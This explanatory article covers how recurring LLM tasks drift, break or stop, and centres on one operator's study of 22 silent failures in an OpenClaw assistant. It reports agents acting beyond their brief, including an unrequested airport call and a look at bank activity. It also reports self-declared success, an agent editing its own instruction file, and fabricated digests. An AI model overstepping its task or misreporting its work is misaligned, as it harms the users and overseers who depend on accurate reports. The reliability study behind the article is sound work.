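# How recurring tasks run by language models drift or stop over weeks

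## What a recurring task is and how its output can change

A recurring task is an instruction that a language model carries out on a schedule, usually with nobody watching, such as writing a news digest every morning, reviewing code every night, or checking a price every hour. A run is one execution of the task, and the scheduler is the software that starts each run at its set time. Large providers now offer recurring tasks as an ordinary feature. In the example in OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, ChatGPT prepares a brief on the day's meetings, under five headings, every weekday at 9:00. Anthropic's *Set up routines* includes recipes for a daily summary and a Friday digest of a chat channel.

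Over weeks, the output of a recurring task can lose sections, change format, cover more or less than the user asked for, or stop arriving, with no error message to explain why. The cause can be random variation between runs, a change to the model, material that one run leaves behind for the next, or a fault in the systems around the model. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, treats scheduled tasks as a distinct class of work because a clock triggers them rather than a user. This means no user is waiting to read the answer and ask again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be acceptable for an assistant whose work a person reviews but unacceptable for a system that runs alone.

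### One run of a daily digest

A recurring task might be to send a digest with eight sections to a chat channel at 7:00 each morning. First, the scheduler has to start the task. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a model to memory, tools, schedules and messaging. Its scheduler runs outside the model, in a program called the Gateway, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*. If the Gateway is down, no scheduled task starts. If the time zone is wrong, the digest arrives at a different hour. In Hermes, a similar agent, a badly formatted schedule can silently become a one-off job, according to Nous Research's *Cron Troubleshooting*, so the digest arrives only once.

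Some irregular timing is deliberate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts recurring tasks up to 30 minutes late to spread the load on its servers. If it is busy when a task comes due, it runs the task once when it becomes idle, however many scheduled runs it missed (Anthropic, *Run prompts on a schedule*). By design, an hourly check that waits four hours behind a long job therefore produces only one report.

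Faults at this step were common in early 2026. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks and noted that scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire". An upgrade during the study partly fixed this. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes coding agents that kept their own schedules and silently stopped, asked for input or lost context, until its author moved the scheduling into the operating system. Neither work gives a failure rate.

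After the task fires, software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads in a run: instructions, history, notes and, later, tool results. Errors in this step are hard to see from outside because the model will produce an answer from whatever text it receives. For example, Claude Code cuts off its default instruction file for repeated prompts at 25,000 bytes, so a formatting rule past that point never reaches the model.

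Next the model writes its text, choosing each word partly at random, and calls tools such as a web search or a mail connection. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists typical slips in periodic tasks: the model skips a file it should have read first, gets a date format wrong, or changes the order of the steps. If a login has expired or a search returns nothing, the model has less to write from, and the digest comes out short but well formed. The model may also differ from yesterday's, because an OpenClaw job can list fallback models in case the first choice fails (OpenClaw, *Automation payloads*).

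Code then parses the output, for example by splitting it into sections and filling a template. A strict parser rejects a digest that opens with an unexpected greeting, while a lenient one may drop a section whose heading it does not recognise. As a safeguard, OpenClaw prompts the model once more for the actual result if a run's first result is only an interim remark such as "on it". It also reads the structured record of a blocked command so that the run is not recorded as a success.

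The last step is delivery, which can fail even when the run finishes. OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting* lists missing addresses and rejected credentials among the causes. It also lists deliberate silence, where an agent with nothing to report returns an agreed code word and the software posts nothing. Someone watching the chat channel therefore can't tell a day with nothing to report from a scheduler that has stopped. A silent failure is a fault that gives no person a usable warning, whether the run never happened or finished without doing the work. A status of "done" is weak evidence of success by itself. *Loop Engineering* (2026), on coding agents in production, describes "self-attested completion", in which the worker that performed an action also declares it a success, based on an intermediate signal. For the digest, that signal might be a mail server accepting a message with three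 empty sections.

### Structure, scope and coverage

Structure is the form of the output. The simplest measure is schema validity, the share of runs whose output passes an output schema. An output schema is a machine-checkable description of the fields and types that the output must have. A schema for the digest might require eight named sections, each with a list of items that have a title, a link and a date. If 27 of 30 runs pass, validity is 90%. The measure catches missing sections, but a section with an empty list may still pass.

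Scope is the job the model actually carries out, which may be wider or narrower than the brief. It can be measured by counting actions outside the brief, per run or as a share of all actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives examples of such actions. Its participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's goals required. These included a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested and a look at bank activity to help with a trip budget. The look at bank activity would not show in a finished digest, so counting such actions requires the log of tool calls as well as the output.

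The wording of the brief affects how often an agent does more than its task calls for a good deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and counted how often the agents overstepped in this way. On Claude Code, the rate was 0.0% when the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch and 17.1% on the same scenarios when it did not. A test prompt with careful limits is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave on a live task whose owner typed one line.

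Coverage is the share of what should be in the output that is in it. With a fixed checklist this is recall: if the watched projects published 20 software releases on a given day and the digest lists 17, recall is 0.85. That works for closed sets such as releases or calendar entries. For "the important news" there is seldom a checklist, and the substitute is to run the same request twice and compare the two lists of items. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either:

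J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Suppose one run lists stories A, B, C, D and E, and a second run a few minutes later lists C, D, E, F and G. Three stories are in both lists and seven are in at least one, so J is 3/7, about 0.43, although each list shares three fifths of its items with the other. The two runs have to be close together in time because the news changes from day to day, so Monday's digest should differ from Tuesday's.

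Overlap measures agreement, not quality. If two runs omit the same story, the omission doesn't lower their overlap. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of the lists that AI search engines return, gives two empty lists a perfect score of 1. Overlap also ignores order, so the study separately recorded whether both lists named the same item first. It ran every prompt 50 times per engine and country.

For open-ended requests, the index can be very low even when nothing is broken. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports ten runs of one research prompt. Across the 45 pairs of runs, the median overlap was 0.12 for the people, organisations and other entities in the reports, and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. Those figures cover only one prompt, and overlap can vary widely between prompts. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared the brands and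 sources in AI search answers within 24-hour windows, and found some prompts that stayed above 0.8 and others that stayed below 0.2. Nobody can therefore tell whether an overlap of 0.2 between two digests indicates a problem without knowing what is normal for that request.

### Variation, drift, breaks and stops

A fair number of digests will be incomplete by chance alone. Suppose that each of the eight sections appears with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A run is then complete with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, so on average four or five of 30 daily runs will lack at least one section, even though nothing has changed between the first day and the last. Wang and colleagues give the chance of at least one failure in K runs as 1 − pᴷ, where p is the probability that a run is correct. In this example, the chance that all 30 digests are complete is 0.98²⁴⁰, or under 1%.

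Such failures can also cluster by chance. If four of the 30 runs are incomplete, there is about a 30% chance that three or more fall in the second half of the month. A reader who saw one bad digest in the first half and three in the second could easily conclude that the task was getting worse. A real decline is just as easy to miss. If the probability per section fell from 0.98 to 0.97, the expected number of incomplete runs would rise from about 4.5 to 6.5, but the monthly count typically varies by two in either direction by chance. One month of daily runs is therefore not enough to establish a change of that size. A fall to 0.90 would be obvious, because about 17 runs would be incomplete.

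The weak assumption in this calculation is that sections go missing independently. Several may be lost together, for instance when the output reaches a length limit. If the losses were independent, only about one run in a hundred would lack two or more sections, so several such runs in a month suggest a common cause.

Better models still show this variation. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task in two benchmarks five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but outcomes still differed between runs. They scored outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A digest that is complete 85% of the time would score 0.49, while one that failed every day would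 score 1 because its outcome never changes. Consistency had improved little across the generations of models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Chance variation doesn't change the distribution of outputs. Drift is a lasting change in that distribution over time. An abrupt break is a lasting change that happens between one run and the next, and a stop is the end of all output. The invented month below shows the number of sections in each day's digest, in blocks of ten days, with a dot for each day without a digest.

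```
variation   8888788888  8888887878  8888878888
drift       8888878888  8878788778  7778677667
break       8887888888  8888777777  7767777777
stop        8888888788  88888888..  ..........
```

The first row has the clump described above, with one incomplete digest in the first half of the month and three in the second. In the drift row, complete digests become rarer over the weeks, without a sudden change on any single day. In the break row, the change comes on day 15, after which digests normally have seven sections. The last row looks healthy until the digests stop, so an average over the digests that arrived would show no problem.

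The shape of the chart is only a rough guide to the cause. A break suggests an event, such as a new model version or an edited prompt, and a slope suggests something that accumulates. But gradual accumulation can also produce a sharp break, for example when a file of notes that grows a little every day crosses a size limit on day 15.

### Which model answers, and what it has already read

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version, so a task that calls a model by its alias can change suddenly even if its owner edits nothing. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. It can be hard to find out later when an alias moved. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks when gpt-4o began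 to point to the snapshot of 6 August 2024.

An undated model name can be either an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that such undated names always point to the latest version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version, but its list of snapshots and aliases contains only the undated gpt-6-astra.

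Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model snapshot's ID. However, it says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

Tasks also differ in whether each run begins in a fresh session or all runs share a continuing one. In a fresh session the model starts without the transcript of earlier runs, while in a continuing session it also reads yesterday's digest, at least until the software shortens the history. The model can then use one odd digest as the pattern for the next, so the independence in the eight-section example no longer holds.

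Whether a recurring task starts in a fresh session or sees earlier conversation often depends on the default. An OpenClaw job created from the command line runs in a fresh session, while one set up in a chat reads the recent part of that chat and posts its result there. OpenClaw also has a heartbeat, a periodic turn in which the agent checks for work with the full context of its main session. It runs every 30 minutes unless the user changes the interval. OpenClaw's *Automation* warns that heartbeats, unlike scheduled jobs, never create task records, which makes a later audit harder. Hermes also runs heartbeats in the current conversation and scheduled jobs in a new session each time, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

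A run that starts in a fresh session can still be affected by earlier runs. Shapira and colleagues describe how OpenClaw puts a set of files, including the agent's operating instructions, into the context on every turn. The agent can edit those files, so a change it makes in one run can carry over to the next even though the transcript is gone.

### "Consistency decay" as a hypothesis

"Consistency decay" is not an established technical term for these changes, and similar terms already have other meanings. *DeduCE* (2025) uses "decay" for the fall in a model's deductive consistency as a problem needs more reasoning steps, which happens within one answer rather than over weeks. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) uses "skill drift" for saved procedures that go stale because the services or settings they rely on have changed. *Loop Engineering* uses "context drift" for cases where somebody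 changes the plan or the code after an agent has reasoned about it.

The evidence on recurring tasks is scattered across research on agent reliability, studies of AI search, monitoring of commercial models and the records of people who run such tasks. Much of it measures how much runs differ at one time, not how much they change over time, so steady worsening has to be shown in each case. Showing it takes repeated runs close together to measure the ordinary spread, then the same request and checks over weeks, and a decline too large for that spread to explain. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time because reliability may decline unnoticed as the world moves away from the conditions of the original test. Their results compare models with different release dates and do not follow any one model from week to week.

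## Forty scheduled jobs in one personal assistant over eight weeks

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, has run a personal assistant built on OpenClaw since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs on a Mac Mini, including digests of new research papers, a nightly synthesis of saved notes and a weekly review, and sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord. In June 2026 Wu published a study of 22 incidents of silent failure in this system, dated between April 9 and June 2. Each incident has a written postmortem that reconstructs the chain of causes, so the study can often explain exactly why a digest came out thin or never arrived.

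The assistant's safeguards included access to models from eight providers. By the end of the study, its code also had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of software one at a time, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system's configuration and running state with its operators' written rules. Most of the incidents happened while all of these tests and checks were passing.

Wu's rule for including an incident was that the fault had to go on for some time while the system's indicators showed it as healthy. Wu also included a few cases where an alert arrived but gave no information a person could act on. For example, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was that daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The provider's reply included this explanation, but three programs in a row shortened the message as they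 passed it on, and the explanation was lost. Wu concedes that another observer might decide differently about two or three such incidents.

Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by mechanism:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A. Environment and platform quirks | Code behaves differently on the machine that runs it than it did in development |
| B. Mismatched design assumptions | One part of the system relies on something that another part does not do |
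| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | Software detects the error, but the message disappears or loses its cause on the way |
| D. Chained fabrication | An error ends up where the system expects content, and comes out as plausible text |
| E. Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | Nobody carried out a necessary step, or the tools for investigating were failing too |

Class E is the largest, with eight incidents, and includes the longest silences. Class D has four, but Wu considers it the most dangerous and calls its failures "fail-plausible".

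### Jobs that never ran and replies that never arrived

In one of the simplest incidents, a new job that was supposed to write an analysis every evening did not start because nobody added it to the crontab, the file that lists what the computer's scheduler should start and when. The code was finished and tested, and the assistant's registry listed the job as enabled, but this last step depended on someone remembering it. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) reports that the job missed its 22:30 run twice before the user noticed, 48 hours after it should have started.

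A monitor that searches logs for errors cannot detect a job that never starts, because the job writes no log. Two small bugs made the problem worse. The check before deployment looked for only one of the two warnings that indicate a mismatch between the registry and the crontab. The program that edits the crontab did not check whether its edit had succeeded, so it could show a green tick for a rejected edit.

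Wu's remedy was a program that compares the registry with the crontab at every audit and can add missing lines. After a week of observation, it found 36 jobs declared and 36 scheduled. Wu later released it as part of a package, *openclaw-ontology-engine*. A bug in the repair feature added duplicate crontab lines three times, and Wu then restricted audits to reporting what they would change.

The comparison also covers only jobs entered in the registry. Months later, Wu (2026) reported in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* that a weekly check for software upgrades had existed only in the documentation for four months, with no crontab line, no deployed code and no way to raise an alert. A completion signal, which a job sends only after producing checked output, would have exposed either gap only if something had been waiting for it.

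A job can also fail because its crontab line exists but contains a mistake. On April 8, the day before the study period began, a user remarked that no paper notifications had come for three days. The crontab lines for three jobs lacked the prefix that loads the system's settings. Without those settings, the software replaced the user's phone number with a placeholder, and every WhatsApp message from these jobs went to the placeholder number without any error appearing in the logs.

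In another incident the assistant stopped answering. OpenClaw's heartbeat takes its instructions from a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent normally reads a checklist in that file and then either messages the user or quietly confirms that everything is fine, according to an explainer from United Nations University. After dealing with an alert, Wu's agent used the instruction file for its own notes and wrote there that the task was complete.

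Once the file had content, the heartbeat rules took effect. They required the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement whenever nothing needed attention, but the model also gave that reply to the user's ordinary messages. The gateway removes the acknowledgement from outgoing messages so that users don't receive it every half hour, which left nothing to send. The user got no replies for 13 hours, even though each component worked as its designers intended. Wu's assistant now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to that file.

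The longest silence lasted 60 days, more than the study period, so the fault must have started before April 9. It involved a backup to an external drive that kept failing with a permission error. Over several weeks Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership and a loose connection. The backup failed because macOS by default denies full disk access to programs started by the scheduler.

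The search took so long partly because the diagnostic tools were subject to the same restriction. When one of them tried to list the programs using the disk, macOS refused, the tool returned an empty list, and the diagnosis recorded the result as normal. Only the macOS log showed the refusals. Wu's tools now record when macOS refuses a request, so an empty result means there was nothing to find.

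Wu concludes from these and similar cases that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends on where the fault is and has little to do with how complicated the code is. Tests or the next run soon expose an ordinary programming error, but a missing crontab line or a problem with a system permission can go unnoticed for weeks because no test covers those parts of the system.

### Output that arrived in the wrong form

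In two incidents, the structure of the output changed while the messages kept arriving. In one, a program read the model's answer by counting lines. Suppose each item in a digest has three lines: a title, a rating and a separator. If the model omits one line from the second item, the program assigns every later line to the wrong field, and all the remaining items are wrong. Wu's users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title.

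This is how a little random variation becomes a visible fault. If each digest has ten items of three lines each, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of omitting any given line, about 3% of digests would contain an omission. A daily digest would then break roughly once a month, with good ones before and after, and a rerun would almost always look fine. The fault can be remedied by having the model label each field and the program look for the labels, so that an omitted line removes one field and leaves the others in place. An output schema could also catch the fault if it included stricter rules for a title than that it must be text.

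In the other incident, a digest went out in three message windows instead of four. The code that divided the text had passed 12 tests, but those tests used a heading format that never appeared in the real digest. The code and the tests were based on the same wrong assumption, so more tests of the same kind would not have caught the fault. Unlike the omitted line, this fault was deterministic and would have recurred in every digest with the same headings.

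### How an encoding error became a "platform crisis"

The incident that best shows what Wu means by "fail-plausible" began in the nightly synthesis, which draws on about 290 notes. The job works in two stages. Model calls first extract what Wu terms signals from batches of notes, and a final call then looks for connections among them. One night the following happened:

1. A piece of text from the web contained a damaged Unicode character. The program that was writing the request to the model crashed on it halfway through.
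2. The incomplete request went out, and the receiving software rejected it with an error message.
3. A logging function printed that message to standard output, the channel through which a program hands over its results. The script that had called the program took whatever arrived there to be extracted signals.
4. The store of signals filled with copies of "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
5. The final model call received these lines with the instruction to find connections across fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it out as that night's digest.

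Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, and the crisis did not exist. Error codes often appear in texts about platforms in trouble, so the story was a likely continuation of the model's input.

Wu divides nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. Here the trigger was the damaged character. The amplifier was the logging function, because it turned a failed request into input for the next stage. The concealer seems to have been the final model call. If the job had printed its signals directly, the reader would have seen a page of error messages and known at once that something had broken.

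Cleaning up damaged characters removes one trigger, but web content will contain others. Wu cleaned them up and added warnings to the prompt, but the most important repair was changing a few characters of code to send log messages to the separate channel for errors. After that, a failed request could no longer be mistaken for a signal, whatever had caused the failure.

Wu reports that whenever a fault recurred during the study, the earlier repair had fixed only its trigger. In one case, the operators added a missing import (a line that makes a software library available) to one script. Two days later, a bulk-editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. All eight had a guard that let the job continue if its validation crashed, so the jobs ran without validation and reported no problem.

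Two of the other fabrications show that accurate input can also mislead a model if nothing marks where it came from. In one, a watchdog's alert entered the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered that it had received the follow-up task and told the user to grant the scheduler full disk access. In the other, the job that wrote an evening digest received a list of papers related to the user's project. The model inferred that the project had been released, and it announced a version number that appeared only in an internal change log.

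The advice about disk access later turned out to be roughly right for the failed backups, an unrelated problem. Wu reasonably still counts it as a fabrication because nothing in the context supported it.

In the last of the four, the model call for the weekly review failed, and a simple filter took over and sent out leftover headings as if they were findings. The status file recorded that a model had written the review, because the code always recorded that. For weeks, the result looked good enough to pass a casual glance.

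### Who noticed

A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output as a user would. The discoveries began with remarks as simple as "this digest looks shallow". Wu began setting aside half an hour a week to read the output, with no coding allowed, and continued to find more this way than through the automated checks.

The contrast with the tests is less striking than it sounds, because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. As Wu acknowledges, this selection rule alone keeps the tests' share close to zero. The test total also dates from the end of the study. In early April, Wu counted 692 unit tests and 36 governance checks, so the first incidents got past a much smaller set.

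The 70% is harder to dismiss, but it is an approximate share from one system with an unusually attentive user. Wu also read the digests knowing how they were made. A digest sent to a busy team channel, where each member assumes another has read it, might well do worse.

The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by June, and at least one of them is now known. On September 28 a routine question led to a count that should have been positive but was zero. Wu found that for about five months two jobs had been passing new material to the note-writing program with options it did not support. The program discarded the material, saved a note containing only the name of an option, and reported success. It did this 327 times, and the empty notes went into the weekly review and the nightly synthesis. The failure would have begun in late April, so it was probably under way for much of the study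 period, though it is not among the study's 22 incidents. Silences can therefore last longer than the published range of 13 hours to 60 days.

Wu then tried to automate the reading with a program that checks each day's output against five fixed rules, each taken from a past incident. One rule looks for error codes in text meant for the user, and another looks for the same filler sentence repeated three times. If a rule matches, a model examines the text and must quote the words it flags. The program discards any quotation that does not appear in the text.

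Tested alone, the fixed rules caught all six known cases, as expected, since the rules came from those cases. They raised no false alarms on four sound texts. They missed all four fabrications of a kind that Wu had not written rules for, such as a false claim that a conference had accepted a paper. Even with only four cases, these misses are more informative than the catches, because an invented conference acceptance reads exactly like a real one, so a rule about wording cannot detect it.

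The program then ran for 12 days in which it could lower quality scores and alert a person, and it flagged nothing. Wu had promised in advance not to present a quiet period as a success, and so reports the precision as undefined. The program also flagged nothing in another 56 daily records, up to October 5. During those weeks, Wu read a nightly synthesis and found two false labels for the reliability of sources, one of which was a category the model had made up. This led to a sixth rule.

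The automated reader had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the trial. It once reported that a healthy file broke off in the middle of a word because it had read only the first 2,000 characters. For about two months, its tests wrote invented failures into the production record. On the day Wu let its verdicts affect scores, they reached the list of problems only after the scoring prompt had been put together. They therefore changed nothing, although the report listed them as affecting the score. Automated reading is still worthwhile for known faults, since it happens every day and a person's attention wanders. Wu still relies on people for new kinds of faults.

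### Audits, and checks that checked nothing

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the audit, as it stood before each one, could not have caught any of them, though it might have given a partial early warning in two cases. In 12 of the 15, the fault involved something no check had ever covered. Wu judged that the guards added afterwards would block the same kind of failure in 13 cases. Wu concludes that audits are good at stopping known failures from recurring but poor at predicting new ones.

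*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, repeats this as a general finding that audits cannot predict failures. The figures do not support so broad a claim, because the 15 cases are all failures that had already got past the audit, which made a score near zero almost certain. A fair estimate of how often audits prevent trouble would also count the faults they caught in time. The 12 cases are better evidence, because they show that the audit mostly failed through gaps in what it covered, which better versions of the existing checks would not have fixed.

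The 13 of 15 is the operators' assessment of their own guards, not a count of recurrences that the guards stopped, and it includes guards they thought would be at least half effective. The same people classified all the incidents, with help from Anthropic's Claude, which had also helped to build the system and write up the study. No outsider repeated the classification. Wu answers that the classes have practical consequences, since each one leads to a scanner that searches the code for similar faults, and anybody can check what the scanner finds in the public repository. That is a reasonable defence of the scanners, but it does not show whether another person would have classified the incidents the same way.

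Some of the checks behind the green indicators tested nothing. The program that ran the governance checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had theirs in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program ran an empty piece of code, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. Wu says this went on for months. Only 36 checks existed on April 9, so the full 67 can hardly have been empty for more than about eight weeks. They made up about one in twelve of the eventual 827 checks.

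Wu found the empty checks through a method Wu calls sabotage validation. The operator deliberately causes the fault that a check is meant to detect, confirms that the check raises an alarm, and undoes the change. For the eight-section digest described earlier, this would mean deleting a section from a test copy and running the check for missing sections. If the check still passes, it does not work. A new governance check still passed when Wu tested it this way, and Wu found the other empty checks while looking for the reason. The method also exposed checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and found it in their own text.

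Wu tested the automated reader the opposite way, by switching off one rule and checking that the known bad text then got through. It did in all six cases. This test identifies which rule had been catching the text, whereas deleting a section shows only that some check responds. Both methods take little effort and would suit a recurring task with only two or three checks.

A check also has to respond sensibly when it cannot run. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026) describes a program that searched code for passwords and confidential material before each commit, the step that saves a change to a repository. Because a software library it needed was missing, the program printed a message that it could not run and then allowed the commit. Nobody saw the message in time. One could test for this failure by deliberately removing the library and checking whether a commit still goes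 through.

Testing a check with deliberate faults shows only that it responds to the problem its author had in mind. Wu replayed ten known incidents and six suspected weak points against the live code. The checks caught all 16, but only after the suspected weak points had prompted additions to the checks. A later repair to the nightly synthesis came with 22 passing tests, which confirmed that the new mechanism worked but did not measure whether the digest had improved. It had not.

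### Which failures need a language model

Most of these incidents could have happened to any scheduled software, including the job that nobody scheduled, the backup without permission, and the tests with the wrong headings. The digest that failed with a 502 error is also an ordinary case of software passing on an error badly, although the exhausted quota was for a model.

The line-counting program's failure was partly an ordinary software fault and partly due to the model. Counting lines is an old mistake, but most programs produce the same lines every time, so the mistake shows up when somebody changes the format. A model can leave out a line on any day with the same prompt, so the fault is intermittent and much harder to reproduce. The 13 hours of silence required both an agent to choose the name of its own notes file and a model to follow the instructions that the file triggered.

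The invented crisis depended most on the model. An ordinary program could have made every mistake up to the last step, but its final output would have been visibly wrong. A model invented content in only three of the 22 incidents, and a plain filter produced the fourth fabrication. Those three deserve more attention than their number suggests because they showed none of the usual signs of failure, such as an error message or an empty page.

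Wu later labelled 24 incidents, the original 22 and two more, by whether a program that reads the output could have detected them. In 16 cases there was no text to read. The output contained clear evidence in three cases and partial evidence in five. These labels are only a rough guide to which failures are peculiar to models, because the muted replies left no text but still depended on a model. Better proofreading of the digests, by people or machines, would still have missed most of these incidents.

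These proportions may not hold elsewhere. Wu's assistant runs on one computer with one operating system, and its operators themselves built much of the software around the models. A user of a hosted scheduling service doesn't have to remember a crontab and would probably see a smaller share of such faults, though not necessarily fewer invented stories.

Almost all of these failures began with an identifiable event, and few would have appeared on a chart as a gradual decline. The clearest exception was found in August, after the study had ended. The nightly synthesis took its material from a fixed stretch at one end of an archive that grew every day, and Wu noticed that nearly all its citations came from a single month. The first repair, which had 22 passing tests, moved the stretch to the other end. The citations then came almost entirely from August, and the operators at first said this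 was intended. The citations spread over five months only after the program began choosing material by its content.

The same job had also been cutting off the end of an alphabetical list of sources, which dropped four of them, although the digest's footer stated that all 19 had been analysed. When a job reads a fixed amount of a growing archive, that amount is a smaller share of the archive every day, so coverage can fall steadily for months with the same model and prompt. A reader who sees a synthesis that cites only one month and omits four sources may conclude that the model has become less thorough.

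## Scheduled tasks that pause, or run without doing the work

Hosted scheduling services have their own rules for when a task pauses, expires or loses runs. Some of these rules have a good purpose, such as stopping forgotten tasks from running forever. But someone who only reads the output can't tell a paused task from a broken one.

### When a schedule stops

The rules below come from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, and GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. Anthropic used to call Claude Code's cloud tasks "routines". Claude Code's session tasks each belong to a single session. GitHub Actions runs jobs for code repositories, and Anthropic suggests it as another way to run Claude on a schedule.

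| Service | Event | Effect on the task | Does it restart by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The task is inactive, or someone archives or deletes its chat | It may pause | No |
| ChatGPT | An action needs approval | It pauses | Not until the user reviews the action |
| ChatGPT | A monitoring task meets its end condition | It ends | No |
| Claude Code, cloud task | The account reaches its usage limit | Anthropic rejects further runs, unless paid overage is on | Yes, when the usage window resets |
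| Claude Code, cloud task | The GitHub connection expires | It skips runs for up to 72 hours, then turns off | Only if the user reconnects within the 72 hours |
| Claude Code, cloud task | The user's subscription pauses | It goes on hold | No |
| Claude Code, session task | Seven days pass after its creation | It runs one last time and deletes itself | No |
| GitHub Actions | A public repository has no activity for 60 days | GitHub disables the schedule | No |

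OpenAI does not define inactivity or give a number of days, so a ChatGPT user cannot predict when a task will pause for inactivity. Archiving a chat may also pause a scheduled digest attached to it. A task that has only read mail for weeks may pause the first time it tries to send a reply, because actions that send messages or change outside data may need approval.

If a task's GitHub connection expires on a Friday evening and the user reconnects on Monday morning, the task resumes on its own, having skipped the weekend. If the user waits until Tuesday, the task will be off, and the user must also switch it back on after reconnecting.

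Session tasks in Claude Code are the easiest scheduled tasks to lose. They expire after seven days, so a daily digest set up this way runs for a week and then disappears. Anthropic describes the expiry as a limit on how long a forgotten loop can run. It also applies to loops in which the agent chooses when to run next. Closing the terminal stops a session task sooner. If the user resumes the session within the seven days, Claude Code restores the task but does not make up the missed runs.

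The Claude desktop app also has local tasks, which run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. After a gap, the app starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time and discards the rest. Anthropic warns that a task scheduled for 9:00 might therefore run at 23:00. A more serious problem is that the catch-up run can miss material. If the computer is asleep for six mornings and the prompt limits each digest to the last 24 hours of news, the catch-up digest omits most of the week but still looks complete. Writing the prompt to cover everything since the last successful digest avoids this, provided the task records when that digest ran.

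GitHub Actions can stop a task that has worked every day, because a digest that only posts to a chat channel changes nothing in its repository, and the repository can count as inactive after 60 days. GitHub also disables schedules by default in forks of public repositories, including forks of somebody else's digest project, according to GitHub's *Disable and enable workflows*. GitHub may drop queued jobs when load is very high, and it names the start of every hour as a busy time, so a digest set for 7:07 is a little safer than one set for 7:00. Notifications about scheduled jobs go to whoever last edited the line with the schedule, who may have left the team.

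Hourly caps matter less for ordinary schedules. MakerKit's *Claude Code Routines*, a guide from a company that sells software templates, puts the cap on scheduled cloud runs at 100 an hour per account. Runs beyond that wait for the limit to reset. Tasks triggered by GitHub events are at greater risk, because Anthropic drops events beyond the cap. A code reviewer that starts with each new pull request could miss some on a busy afternoon, and its history would show no runs for them.

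### What "Succeeded" means

A run can start and still do nothing useful. In Claude Code's history of cloud runs, "Succeeded" means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Anthropic warns that this status doesn't show whether Claude did what the prompt asked. MakerKit similarly says that a green status means only that the session started and exited without an infrastructure error.

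Anthropic lists three problems that appear only in the transcript of a successful run. The first is blocked network requests. By default, a cloud task can reach package registries, cloud providers and common development sites, and requests to any other host fail with a 403 error. A digest whose script fetches pages from a newspaper's site would therefore fail to get them from the first day unless the user had added that site to the allowed list.

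The second is a missing connector, the link between Claude and an outside service such as Slack. Without it, the model may write a good digest but be unable to post it. The third is any other work that Claude could not complete.

A run can also stop partway and wait for permission. Cloud runs normally use a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user. After repeated blocks, a permission prompt appears in the run's session and stays there until somebody answers it, which is unlikely to happen overnight. A successful run can also look like a failure, because its status changes to "Cancelled" if a user archives its session. Anyone who counts failures from the history has to allow for these archived runs.

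A small Japanese company uses Claude Code to run much of its business. On November 23, 2026, three of its scheduled morning runs, for a management review, the news and a data update, had the status "SUCCEEDED" but had done nothing. They had failed to fetch the company's repository because newly created sessions had no repository attached (oaoage, 2026, *Claude Code の定期実行が「成功」なのに何もしていなかった日の記録と、直した5か所と指示文のひな形*).

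The first repair added steps at the top of the instructions for fetching the repository, but the runs failed again the next morning. In the second repair, the company rebuilt 13 tasks at once, and four of them stopped the next morning. This is one company's experience, but it shows why a repair to a recurring task should be tested by checking the task's output. The "Succeeded" label had been there from the start, so it could not show whether a repair had worked.

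Claude Code can help diagnose a run that did no work, but the user has to notice the problem first. If the user asks why last night's review did nothing, for example, Claude will read the run's log and look for tool errors and refused permissions.

### Nine days of failures under a healthy scheduler

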